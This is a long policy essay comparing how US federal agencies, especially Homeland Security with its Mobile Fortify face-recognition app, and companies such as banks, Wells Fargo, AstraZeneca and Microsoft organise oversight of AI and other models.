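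The other accounts are harder to believe. NASA's spokesperson said the proper guardrails were in place, but NASA's own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The fields VA filled in are also the department's description of its own work.

Five departments had posted nothing new. DHS had some excuse, since a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that agencies had been working on similar practices since OMB's first memorandum in March 2024.

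A waiver was the lawful way to keep running a system that missed a minimum practice, but waivers were rare. FedScoop cites one from the Energy Department, whose chief AI officer had waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that draws lessons from document searches. But the department had rated the tool not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver.

The lack of waivers does not mean that every agency complied, because a component that is running late may never ask for one. The EPA had a high-impact system in use that had not met all the requirements, and FedScoop reported neither a waiver nor a shutdown.

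That left OMB to enforce its own deadline. Neither FedScoop's April survey nor its July report on DHS describes any OMB action against an agency that missed it. OMB reviews agency budgets, so it may have applied pressure privately. But if agencies expected no consequence, a component whose system missed the deadline had little reason to switch it off.

### Homeland Security's rules in January 2025

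DHS is the most important case because it missed the deadline for a high-impact system it was already using to identify people on the street. Before that system existed, the department had strict rules for face recognition.

DHS issued Directive 026-11 in September 2023 to cover every tool that compares or captures faces. According to DHS (2023), it required tests for bias and barred staff from using face recognition as the sole basis for any enforcement action. Three headquarters offices also had to review each new use: the Privacy Office, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and the office of the chief information officer. Homeland Security Today reported that the chief information officer approved these tools in coordination with the head of the relevant component.

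Headquarters carried out at least some of these checks. In January 2025 it published performance reviews of eight priority uses, based partly on direct testing. Eric Hysen, who had been chief information officer and CAIO, said the systems "performed extremely well for diverse demographic groups," according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

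The department's wider controls were weaker. That same month, its inspector general praised DHS for appointing a CAIO and taking inventory of its AI, then identified 20 areas that needed work, as Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* reported. DHS had published an AI strategy in 2020 but never produced the plan for coordinating AI work across the department and tracking its progress. The inspector general wanted the components to adopt the department's process for identifying, assessing and tracking their AI uses. It was also unclear when AI that might affect privacy or rights needed a compliance review by the Privacy Office, which made staff more likely to skip required reviews. DHS agreed with the findings.

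Earlier inspector general's reports had found similar problems. One, summarized in Biometric Update's *Is data privacy a priority for DHS?*, found that the Privacy Office had no controls to make sure staff completed the required privacy paperwork. Another, listed by Homeland Security Today, found that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had bought and used commercial telemetry data, such as phone location records, without following privacy policies. Components were bypassing headquarters even when headquarters had the stricter rules.

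### Who approved Mobile Fortify

DHS removed Directive 026-11 from its website between February 14 and 19, 2025, according to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center and three people who had been observing immigration agents. Around February 25, DHS marked its 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps as archived. That policy had let apps collect personal information only when a mission directly required it, and staff had to document the reason. The mass firings at the civil rights office, one of the directive's three reviewers, followed in March.

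ICE and CBP began using the Mobile Fortify app in May 2025. An agent uses a government phone to photograph someone, and the app searches for the face in CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which holds photographs of people entering the country. If it finds no match, the agent can take fingerprints with the phone's camera and search a second database. The app may return a name, date of birth, possible citizenship and family relationships. CBP keeps the photograph and its location for 15 years, even if there is no match or the person is a US citizen.

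The approval rests on a privacy threshold analysis, a short form DHS uses to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice describing the records it will keep. The 2023 version of DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* form describes the analysis as the "official determination by the DHS Privacy Office," a headquarters office. Reason's *Don't Want ICE To Scan Your Face?* (2025) reported that the privacy offices of ICE and CBP prepared the analysis for Mobile Fortify together.

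The two components' privacy officers found the app "privacy sensitive" and said it required both an impact assessment and a public notice, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. But they also decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient" (quoted in EPIC, 2025). ICE pointed to a 2019 assessment of its Enforcement Integrated Database, so it published no assessment of the app itself.

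On the public evidence, the privacy decision came from the components, and none of these accounts names a headquarters official who approved the app. The 2023 directive would have required approval by the department's chief information officer, testing for bias, and review by the Privacy Office and the civil rights office as a new use. Under the 2016 mobile policy, the threshold analysis was a first screening and could not serve as final authorization. Biometric Update notes that the Mobile Fortify analysis cites that policy, even though the department had archived the policy.

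The order of events is not entirely clear. Some accounts date the analysis to February 2025, while EPIC dates it May 12, 2025. Officials may have drafted it in February and approved it in May, which would fit, since agents started using the app that month. A final approval in early February would have come while the directive was still on the website. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, WIRED reviewed department records and reported that the approval came after headquarters had dismantled centralized privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits on face recognition.

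### The department's authority and the critics' case

DHS has said little in public about the app, so its position has to be inferred mostly from its paperwork. When 404 Media asked about the app in October 2025, the department replied that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods."

The threshold analysis relies on the Immigration and Nationality Act and a 1996 immigration law, which authorize officers to enforce immigration law and check identities. It also ties the app to President Trump's executive order of January 20, 2025 on immigration enforcement. ICE gives people no chance to decline a scan. It reasons that the app has to cover anyone an officer encounters, because the officer cannot tell whether someone is a citizen before checking. In its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), DHS says the app helps officers who must confirm identities in the field with limited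 information. This argument has some merit, since officers have always had to work out whom they have stopped, and a quick scan might clear a citizen who isn't carrying papers.

ICE gave a fuller account in an April 2026 letter to Representative Maxwell Frost, which EPIC's complaint quotes. Acting Director Todd Lyons wrote that ICE collects biographic and biometric information to identify people its officers engage with, including some it does not arrest. He said officers had gathered information on people at protests who might be obstructing or interfering with ICE's work, and that ICE treats this information as an official government record.

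Critics reply that both immigration laws are older than phone-based face recognition, and that nothing in the analysis suggests Congress had street scans of citizens in mind. They also say the 2019 assessment covers people ICE is already investigating or trying to remove and whose identity it wants to confirm, while agents use Mobile Fortify on people they have never heard of. EPIC and 24 other groups made this argument about the assessment in a November 2025 letter to the department's chief privacy officer, and asked whether Directive 026-11 was still in force.

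How ICE treats a match may matter more than the paperwork. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE officials had told him they would put a match ahead of a birth certificate. Under the directive, ICE could not have taken enforcement action on a match alone. By contrast, when there is a problem with a match at a border crossing or an airport, CBP and the Transportation Security Administration check the traveler's identity documents, according to EPIC's letter. CBP built Mobile Fortify, so the component that knew the technology best had a more cautious rule than ICE, which used it on the street. Advocates of a central office expect this kind of inconsistency.

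In the case that 404 Media reported, a CBP official testified that agents had scanned a detained woman's face with Mobile Fortify and the app returned two different names, both wrong. WIRED reported more generally that the app cannot reliably verify who someone is. Mobile Fortify has to search a huge collection of images for a stranger, often with a poor picture, while a phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored face.

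A single error cannot show how often the app fails. WIRED counted 100,000 uses by February 2026, and an ICE official later told a conference that there had been more than 200,000, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. If one scan in a thousand returned the wrong person, 200,000 scans would have produced about 200 misidentifications.

ICE has also begun extending the technology to local police who work on its behalf. An app called the ICE Task Force Module lets them scan the faces of people they stop, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). More than 1,000 state and local agencies could be eligible. To withdraw the technology now, a central office would have to reach police departments that do not answer to DHS.

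### From the January inventory to the July update

DHS posted its 2025 inventory on January 28, 2026. It listed more than 200 AI uses, almost 37% more than in July 2025, and ICE had added 25 of them, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Mobile Fortify, which agents had already been using for eight months, appeared for the first time, listed as a deployed, high-impact use at both ICE and CBP.

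ICE had not finished its AI impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. It had no completed plan for monitoring harm to privacy and civil liberties, no adequate fail-safe, and no way for a person to contest a result. OMB's deadline was still two months away, so the unfinished work did not yet put the app out of compliance. But headquarters could no longer say it didn't know about these gaps, because DHS itself had published them.

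On April 3 the department had to confirm that ICE had finished this work, obtain a waiver or stop the app. In its April survey, FedScoop found no updated inventory from DHS and described the app as in use. No published account mentions the department's CAIO acting on the app, although M-25-21 lets that officer grant waivers and makes the officer partly responsible for discontinuing systems.

DHS posted its update in July. FedScoop reported that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its more than 50 high-impact uses. The article does not mention Mobile Fortify. ICE may have completed the checks by April 3 and published them late because of the shutdown, or completed them after that date while agents kept scanning. Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July with uses that had previously shown no safeguards.

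Some entries in the July update are odd. ICE moved a license-plate reader back to the pilot stage, which can exempt a tool from the minimum practices, even though DHS had said the reader became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress." The inventory gives no reason for the change, which is a real restraint if agents now use the reader less widely. A translation tool for immigration interviews was listed in January as not yet deployed, but the July version gives a start date of June 2025, so the tool had been running for about a year before the public list showed it in use. The Transportation Security Administration put a high-impact screening tool into use on June 11 and marked the appeal process as not applicable.

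Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised DHS for revisiting the list, but thought the inconsistencies suggested that several people had checked entries by different standards. That would be a failure of central coordination, which the inspector general had asked DHS to improve 18 months earlier.

### Two tools that ICE retired

ICE did stop using some AI. Between January and July 2026 it retired two tools that it had labeled high-impact.

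The older tool was the "Hurricane Score," which ICE had used since February 2019. It scored noncitizens living in the community, instead of in detention, while their cases proceeded. Scores ranged from one to five, and a high score meant that the person might go into hiding. The other tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. ICE started using it in January 2026, when the inventory still listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review as in progress.

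FedScoop reported no official reason for either decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended, and noted that similar predictive models had caused major controversies in other countries. ICE may also have had less use for the score, which covered people living outside detention, after a January 2025 executive order told DHS to expand detention.

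The résumé tool may be the AI screener in a January NBC News report, which said an error had sent recruits to ICE offices without training. FedScoop could not tell whether they were the same tool. Wade Billings, a founder of the Theia Institute, a think tank, told FedScoop that bias in AI systems leads to ageism and racism, and that screening tools are unfair to applicants who don't know what the software prefers.

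ICE retired both tools around the deadline, and each would otherwise have needed the full set of minimum practices. The rule may have led ICE to give up tools it did not want to document, but the dates would also fit if ICE had simply replaced them. If the deadline did cause the retirements, it ended the use of a seven-year-old score and a hiring aid while a far more consequential app kept running.

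### The audit and the lawsuit

On February 4, 2026, the department's inspector general announced an audit of how DHS secures biometric data and personal information, DHS OIG (2026) told two senators. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the audit would start with ICE and the Office of Biometric Identity Management, which runs the department's biometric databases. The audit covers data security, so it may not address who approved Mobile Fortify or how often the app is wrong.

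On March 2, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari told Congress that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office's work in 10 investigations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The department had also revoked his office's access to several databases, including the Enforcement Integrated Database. ICE had used that database's 2019 assessment to justify Mobile Fortify.

DHS OIG argued in its letter to Congress that the law gives it a right to all of the department's records, with only two exceptions. Cuffari attached an earlier letter in which the department's general counsel, James Percival, wrote that notifying Congress of concerns about access would be in bad faith. In February, Percival had also asked for a list of all the office's investigations so that the secretary could consider whether to use her power to halt any of them. He said that neither he nor the secretary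 had sought to stop an investigation.

In April the shutdown that had slowed the rest of DHS led the inspector general to pause about 85% of audits and reviews. The tracking project's record of the office's reviews, which runs to June 25, lists no findings from the biometrics audit.

Oversight from outside the department has weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks to examine security programs, has lost most of its members and much of its capacity.

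EPIC's lawsuit, filed in federal court in San Diego on July 24, 2026, challenges an alleged secret policy of recording people who protest or observe immigration agents. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, says that in January a Border Patrol agent she had been following by car called her by name and told her he had "facial recognition." Three days later, she says, DHS revoked her membership in Global Entry, a program for faster border screening, without giving a reason. The Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their free speech rights unless the records are part of an authorized law enforcement activity. DHS will presumably rely on that exception, since it says the people it identifies may be interfering with its officers. The tracking project's entry on the case lists no decision on these allegations.

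### Weak headquarters or willing leaders

ICE may have obtained Mobile Fortify because headquarters was too weak to stop it, and a good deal of evidence supports this explanation. Components had ignored privacy policies for years, and the Privacy Office could not make them complete their forms. Component privacy officers wrote the analysis for Mobile Fortify. DHS's inventory listed a translation tool as not yet deployed when it had been running for months.

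But headquarters did exert authority over its components in other matters. In December 2025 the Privacy Office ordered that every future threshold analysis be labeled a "draft", which would exempt it from release under the Freedom of Information Act. Career privacy and records officials at CBP objected that this was illegal, and DHS reportedly removed several of them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure*. The public had learned who signed off on Mobile Fortify because 404 Media obtained its analysis through a records request, and the new order would prevent such releases.

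Then-Secretary Kristi Noem and her adviser Corey Lewandowski also forced more than 15 senior people out of CBP's headquarters between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *At least 15 senior CBP employees were pushed out under Noem* (2026). The article does not connect those departures to privacy or AI, but they show that the secretary could impose her will on a component.

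So the department's leaders probably got the outcome they wanted. They removed the rules that blocked the app, and the analysis that cleared it tied the app to the president's order. A chief information officer serving the same secretary would very likely have approved it too. CBP officials defended the legal limits and the department's central privacy office overruled them, a reversal of the usual roles. People who argue that an overseer's independence matters more than its location would expect this, since neither group had any protection from the secretary.

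The structure still matters. The directive would have required tests for bias before agents used the app, and its ban on relying on a match alone would have contradicted ICE's claim that a match is definitive. A determined secretary could have ignored both requirements, but a court or an inspector general could then have used the breach of a published rule as evidence. EPIC argues that the old policies would have impeded what DHS went on to do, and their removal suggests that someone in the department agreed. They were also easy to remove. DHS took the department-wide directive offline within a month of the inauguration, and nine months later privacy groups were still asking whether it applied.

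The public record doesn't show what happened between headquarters and the components before May 2025. If ICE asked for the app and nobody at headquarters looked at it, the case for a stronger central office mostly holds. If the secretary's office asked for it, a stronger central office might only have approved it faster. EPIC's case could help establish what happened if it goes forward, because a court reviewing an agency's decision normally requires the agency to produce the records behind it.

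## What companies show: banks, a sales scandal and corporate AI offices

At Homeland Security, one secretary controlled both headquarters and the components, so the case cannot show whether a stronger central office would have refused Mobile Fortify. Companies offer a different kind of evidence, because some have moved their reviewers from business units to headquarters, and investigators and regulators have described what happened before and after. Banks have the longest record, because their regulators were writing guidance on checking mathematical models well before most organizations worried about AI.

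### How a bank checks a model

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. One mistake in a model can affect thousands of loans. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury Department that supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating models in 2000. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published broader guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

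The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) makes business units the owners of their models and responsible for how they perform. Each line of business may keep its own inventory, but one party should also keep a list for the whole bank, covering models in use, in development and recently retired. A variation that needs its own validation gets its own entry, so the IRS would probably have had to split the single entry that covered three uses of its audit-selection model. Internal audit tests whether the list is accurate and complete, a check that GAO had to do from outside at the IRS.

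Banks then sort their models by importance, often called tiering, and most thoroughly check those that could badly damage the bank. People who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result generally validate it. They examine its design, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. Developers and users may do some of this work, but an independent party has to review it critically. The bank should review each model at least once a year.

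The central idea of the guidance is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators lack the incentive if their bonuses depend on the model's launch, the competence if they don't understand the mathematics, and the influence if managers can ignore them. According to the guidance, influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organization and support from senior management. The patient safety center at Veterans Affairs had the competence and the incentive to question the AI chat tools, but not the influence.

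The regulators were skeptical of relying on a model's users to find its faults. They acknowledged that users can give valuable business insight and may question results that hurt them. But users rarely challenge results that favor them, and they may take results that look good for the bank as a sign that the model is safe. Advocates of component control would have to explain why a checkpoint manager would behave differently from these users when lines are getting shorter.

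SR 11-7 was also clearer than OMB about who can stop a system. Under SR 11-7, the staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They can let a business unit use a model before validation is finished, but only temporarily and with limits such as a deadline. OMB's independent reviewer, by contrast, sends comments to an official who can sign off despite any objections.

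### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined the other two agencies in issuing it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Generally, validators have no stake in the result | Reviewers need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
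| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Varies with the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | Described as common industry practice |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | Reviewers need the standing and influence to bring about change |

Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is close to the view that location matters less than independence, but the guidance also relaxes the wording on independence. OMB had loosened its rule on independent review in a similar way a year earlier.

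The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applicants. It leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and tells banks to rely on their own risk practices for these. It would not cover a chatbot that summarizes a loan file, for example. According to KPMG, a consulting firm, the regulators plan to ask for public input on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

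Banks also have more freedom to ignore the guidance. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The new text handles immaterial models better than OMB's policy does. A bank may do little testing of a model it considers immaterial, but it should keep track of the model and watch for conditions that would make it important. At Veterans Affairs, the chat tools kept their low rating while clinicians began using them to draft medical notes. This kind of monitoring would have given the department a reason to reconsider the rating.

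Neither version of the guidance shows whether banks that follow it have fewer failures. The best statistical evidence is about the wider risk departments where many of these validators work.

### Risk officers and the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether US banks with strong, independent risk departments took fewer dangerous risks. They scored each bank holding company (a parent company that owns one or more banks) on a Risk Management Index, using information such as whether the company had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. In the 2010 version of the study, they collected this information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies.

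Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had less exposure to extreme losses, or "tail risk", during it. They also had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better stock returns. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets later.

Cautious banks may hire stronger risk officers, in which case the officers could be a sign of caution and not its cause. The result still held up in the 2010 version, which compares each company with itself over time to remove any fixed difference between companies, such as a conservative tradition. That version also controls for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance, and it allows for the possibility that past risk influenced the risk department.

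These are good precautions, but the researchers could not assign risk officers to banks at random. A new chief executive who wanted less risk might promote the risk officer and also sell the riskiest investments, and the drop in risk would look like the result of the promotion alone. The study makes it more likely that strong risk departments help, but it doesn't prove how much.

It also doesn't settle where oversight should sit. An influential chief risk officer works at headquarters and is fairly independent of the business units, so supporters of central offices and supporters of independent reviewers can both cite the result. The result also concerns only danger to the bank, and an AI system that wrongly freezes customers' accounts could hurt a great many people without showing up as tail risk.

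Wells Fargo shows how different those two kinds of danger can be. Its managers believed leaving risk management to the business units had helped the bank get through the 2008 crisis with relatively little damage. But by then the same arrangement was failing to stop employees from opening accounts customers had not asked for.

### Whom Wells Fargo's risk officers answered to

The fullest account of that scandal is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the independent directors of Wells Fargo's board. A law firm working for four directors conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The case did not involve AI, but it is one of the best-documented examples of a large organization whose divisions oversaw themselves.

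The company told the leaders of its business lines to "run it like you own it," and they controlled their own risk and human resources staff as well as sales. The retail bank, called the Community Bank, set targets for how many accounts and cards each branch should sell. Its leaders knew many targets were out of reach and referred to "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to succeed. Daily and monthly reports ranked regions and branches, and in places such as Los Angeles some senior bankers called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Some employees responded by opening accounts without customers' permission.

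Each business line had a group risk officer. The officer in the Community Bank reported directly to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only on a "dotted line" to corporate risk staff, so headquarters could ask the officer for information but did not control her job. The chief risk officer at headquarters, Michael Loughlin, could advise business lines and raise problems with the chief executive and the board, but he could not order changes.

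Loughlin did suspect something was wrong. In September 2012, he asked the Community Bank to explain to a senior risk committee whether its sales goals led to poor sales and high staff turnover. He found the presentation full of jargon and short on numbers. The same month, at a meeting of West Coast managers, two of them told him about heavy sales pressure. Tolstedt then told Lisa Stevens, the executive who had hosted the meeting, to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line." Loughlin called the instruction ridiculous and encouraged Stevens to keep calling him, but he could not overrule Tolstedt.

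People inside the Community Bank recognized the danger, as supporters of component control would predict. Regional leaders complained that the goals produced accounts that customers neither needed nor used. In 2012, a team led by the unit's own human resources staff reported that the way managers rated employees was driving bad behavior. The team's leader recommended that the bank stop raising sales goals, drop one type of goal and consider changing the incentive plan. The Community Bank improved its training and monitoring and lowered the overall goals slightly for 2013, but kept the sales model. The head of human resources also reported to Tolstedt and was unable or unwilling to press her on the main point.

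The Community Bank also had a useful measure of the problem, the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. Customers are unlikely to put money in accounts they never asked for. The share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The unit's leaders treated the nearly empty accounts as an unavoidable result of selling hard. After the bank started paying more attention to sales abuses in 2013, the share rose, and by 2016 it was above 95%.

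### A thousand firings a year

Wells Fargo punished a lot of people for these abuses without asking why so many of them were doing the same thing. In 2002, its lawyers saw a case in Colorado in which nearly an entire branch was cheating on a sales promotion. The bank's insurance against employee fraud normally required it to fire everyone involved, but that would have removed most of the branch's staff, so the bank asked the insurer for an exception. In 2011, 13 people fired from another branch wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, that managers had approved the practice and that it was happening across the Community Bank.

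The independent directors describe a "transactional" habit in the corporate departments, each of which dealt with the complaint in front of it:

- Human resources had records of firings, turnover and complaints, but no means of combining them into one report on sales abuses.
- Employment lawyers estimated the cost of being sued by the people who were fired. In 2013, they found that all such cases over the past year and a half had settled for less than $1 million.
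- Internal audit tested the controls, largely found them effective, and did not think it was its job to ask what was causing the misconduct.

Each department could say, based on the law or its usual practice, that it had done its work. The head of operational risk at headquarters knew that the Community Bank was firing about 1,000 people a year for sales violations, but considered that number low and stable for a business of its size. Loughlin did not learn the figure until April 2014, when he asked for it in a meeting and the answer surprised him.

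Departments also defined harm too narrowly. Well into 2015, they believed that the abuses had not hurt customers because they counted only financial losses such as fees, not the misuse of personal information to open accounts. Federal agencies make a similar choice when they decide whether an AI tool has a "significant effect" on anyone. If they define the term too narrowly, they also leave problems uninvestigated because they have classified them as minor.

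Once headquarters had the facts, it did worse than supporters of central offices might expect. Loughlin reported sales practices to the board as a serious risk in early 2014. By the end of that year he had decided that the Community Bank was making good progress, and in February 2015 his office lowered the rating from "high" to "medium". Three months later, the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank.

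The board did not get the facts either. Its risk committee asked how many people the whole Community Bank had fired, and a presentation in May 2015 gave a figure of 230. The true number for 2014 alone was 1,327. Directors learned only from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had fired about 5,300 people in just over five years.

Moving the risk staff to headquarters earlier would therefore have removed only one obstacle. Stumpf, the chief executive, admired Tolstedt and championed the sales culture, and the corporate departments reported to him. Even a central risk officer with full authority over the Community Bank would have had to tell him that the sales strategy was broken. Loughlin would have been in a stronger position to do so, with better information and control over the unit's risk staff, but he had already been persuaded once that the problem was shrinking.

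The directors blamed the decentralized structure, among other things, and concluded that a strong central risk function is best for managing risk. Their conclusion deserves some caution because the board was investigating a failure that happened under its own oversight. It did criticize itself for not centralizing sooner, for accepting vague plans and for not pressing Stumpf to replace Tolstedt. But Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report failed to identify the root causes, find solutions or restore trust. Blaming a structure can also shift responsibility away from individuals, although the board did fire several executives and cancel or reclaim more than $180 million in pay.

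### The regulators who already knew

Federal regulators had their own examiners working on Wells Fargo, and in early 2010 they asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were gaming the sales system, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) admits that the agency missed several opportunities from that year on. Its examiners focused too much on the bank's processes and too little on the information those processes produced, and they reached conclusions without finding out what caused the complaints.

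An examiner can confirm that a complaints system exists without reading the complaints. Similarly, at the Agriculture Department, inspectors marked the AI inventory requirement as met because the department had published a list.

The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021) examined the regulator more than four years after the scandal broke. That is slow even compared with the federal AI audits, which have taken between several months and two years.

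Secrecy made matters worse. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the House Financial Services Committee's majority staff, found that regulators had known about serious problems across the bank for years without telling the public. From 2013 to 2017, the Federal Reserve used private letters to press the bank to fix its risk management, without success. The committee's Republicans agreed that regulators had been slow but blamed officials appointed under President Obama. Newspaper reports in 2013 and the city attorney's lawsuit in 2015 did more to force action than the examiners had.

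### Moving the risk staff to headquarters

In 2016, Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central risk organization, and it planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. The group risk officers now reported to the chief risk officer, and the Community Bank's head of human resources reported to corporate human resources instead of to the head of the business. The bank combined internal investigations, ethics and complaint oversight in a new office that reported to the full board at least twice a year. It also abolished sales goals in its branches.

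Changing the reporting lines did not quickly enable the bank to manage its risks. The House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) found that in 2016 the business lines were still writing their own risk management plans, while the central team that was supposed to respond to regulators played a supporting role. It concluded that the bank's "federated structure", which was unusual among large banks, had undermined attempts to build a company-wide system. It also blamed a shortage of expertise. The bank paid consultants to draft many of its plans, and regulators complained of receiving "a plan for a plan."

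In February 2018, the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow until it improved. Two months later, the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fined it $1 billion, in part for charging car-loan customers for insurance they did not need. By the bank's count, about 850,000 accounts had duplicate or unnecessary policies. Its supplier had been reporting how often these policies were canceled, so the bank had a warning in its own data, as it had with the empty accounts. In March 2020, the committee's majority staff reported that the bank had not fully satisfied any of the five orders regulators had issued against it since 2016.

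A later order is the closest this case comes to an unsafe AI deployment. In December 2022, the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for harm to more than 16 million accounts. An automated filter for fraudulent deposits had wrongly frozen more than a million accounts, leaving customers without access to their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank had also wrongly denied thousands of requests to change mortgage terms over at least seven years, and some people lost their homes as a result. It had known about the mortgage problem for years before fixing it. The CFPB does not date most of this conduct, so some or all of it may have begun before the risk staff moved, but central control did not end it quickly.

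The bank eventually satisfied the Federal Reserve. In September 2024, another US banking regulator was still criticizing its safeguards against money laundering, according to KFGO. But the Federal Reserve lifted its limit on the bank's growth in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of its 2018 action in March 2026, after two outside reviews of whether the improvements worked, and noted that the work had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The bank had gone from more than a dozen regulatory orders to one, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

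That is good evidence that the bank improved but weak evidence of why. Over the same years it replaced its chief executive twice, hired risk managers from competitors, ended sales goals and spent seven years under a limit that made every delay expensive. The decline in sales abuses probably owes more to the end of the goals than to the new reporting lines. The empty accounts had already become much rarer by 2016, before most of the reorganization could have had an effect.

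For a department thinking of centralizing its AI reviewers, the most useful lesson may be how long the change can take. Wells Fargo took most of a decade, even with far more money than a federal AI office and a regulator limiting its growth.

### AI offices at AstraZeneca and Microsoft

Companies have had specialized AI offices for a much shorter time, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies themselves. An exception is the drug company AstraZeneca, whose business areas have considerable independence. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI against ethical principles (*Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing*, 2022).

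Earlier research on such audits had concentrated on technical matters, such as which fairness metrics to use. The company mainly struggled to apply the same standards across units used to making their own decisions, settle which systems the audit covered, explain the changes to staff, and measure whether any of it made a difference. Federal agencies have also had trouble with consistent standards and scope in their inventories and ratings. Measurement is the most serious problem for anyone comparing structures, because a company that can't measure the results of its oversight can't show that a central office would do better. The study describes one company, so it is most useful as a list of obstacles to expect.

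Microsoft chose a more centralized design. Its Office of Responsible AI writes a standard for the whole company and reviews what it calls sensitive uses, while designated staff in the product groups help their colleagues apply the rules. This hub-and-spoke design resembles the one the Defense Department set out on paper.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire features of its face-analysis service that claimed to infer people's emotions, gender and age. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop. The company linked the decision to its new standard. A central rule ended the sale of a product that customers were already using, and the public record doesn't show any federal chief AI officer doing as much. But this is Microsoft's own account of a success, and the company had little reason to publish cases in which a product group got its way.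 Outside researchers had also been arguing for years that faces are a poor guide to emotions.

### Where companies and agencies differ

Businesses learn from their own losses, as people who favor corporate models for government often say, but they learn much less from harm to others. A bank whose trading model misprices bonds will lose money until someone fixes it. But improper fees on Wells Fargo's unauthorized deposit accounts came to about $2 million, which is trivial for a bank of that size, and its excellent sales figures suggested that business was going well. The 2026 banking guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a bank could follow it closely and give little attention to customers whose harm it cannot measure. A federal component judged on its wait times has the same weakness, and it has no profits or losses to learn from.

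Outside overseers have more power over companies than over federal agencies. The Federal Reserve could stop Wells Fargo from growing, and the bank complied because its leaders wanted growth most. GAO and the inspectors general can only make recommendations, and OMB took no visible action against agencies that missed its April 2026 deadline. OMB would be doing something similar to the Federal Reserve if it withheld money for new AI projects until a department had checked its existing ones, but it would need a president willing to slow adoption.

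Government is more open than companies are. Agencies have to publish inventories, and GAO and inspectors general name the systems they find deficient, usually early enough for people to act. Regulators criticized Wells Fargo in private letters, and the public learned of many of them only when Congress investigated. An advocacy group can sue over Mobile Fortify partly because a records request produced the form that approved it. Bank customers have no comparable right to see a bank's validation reports.

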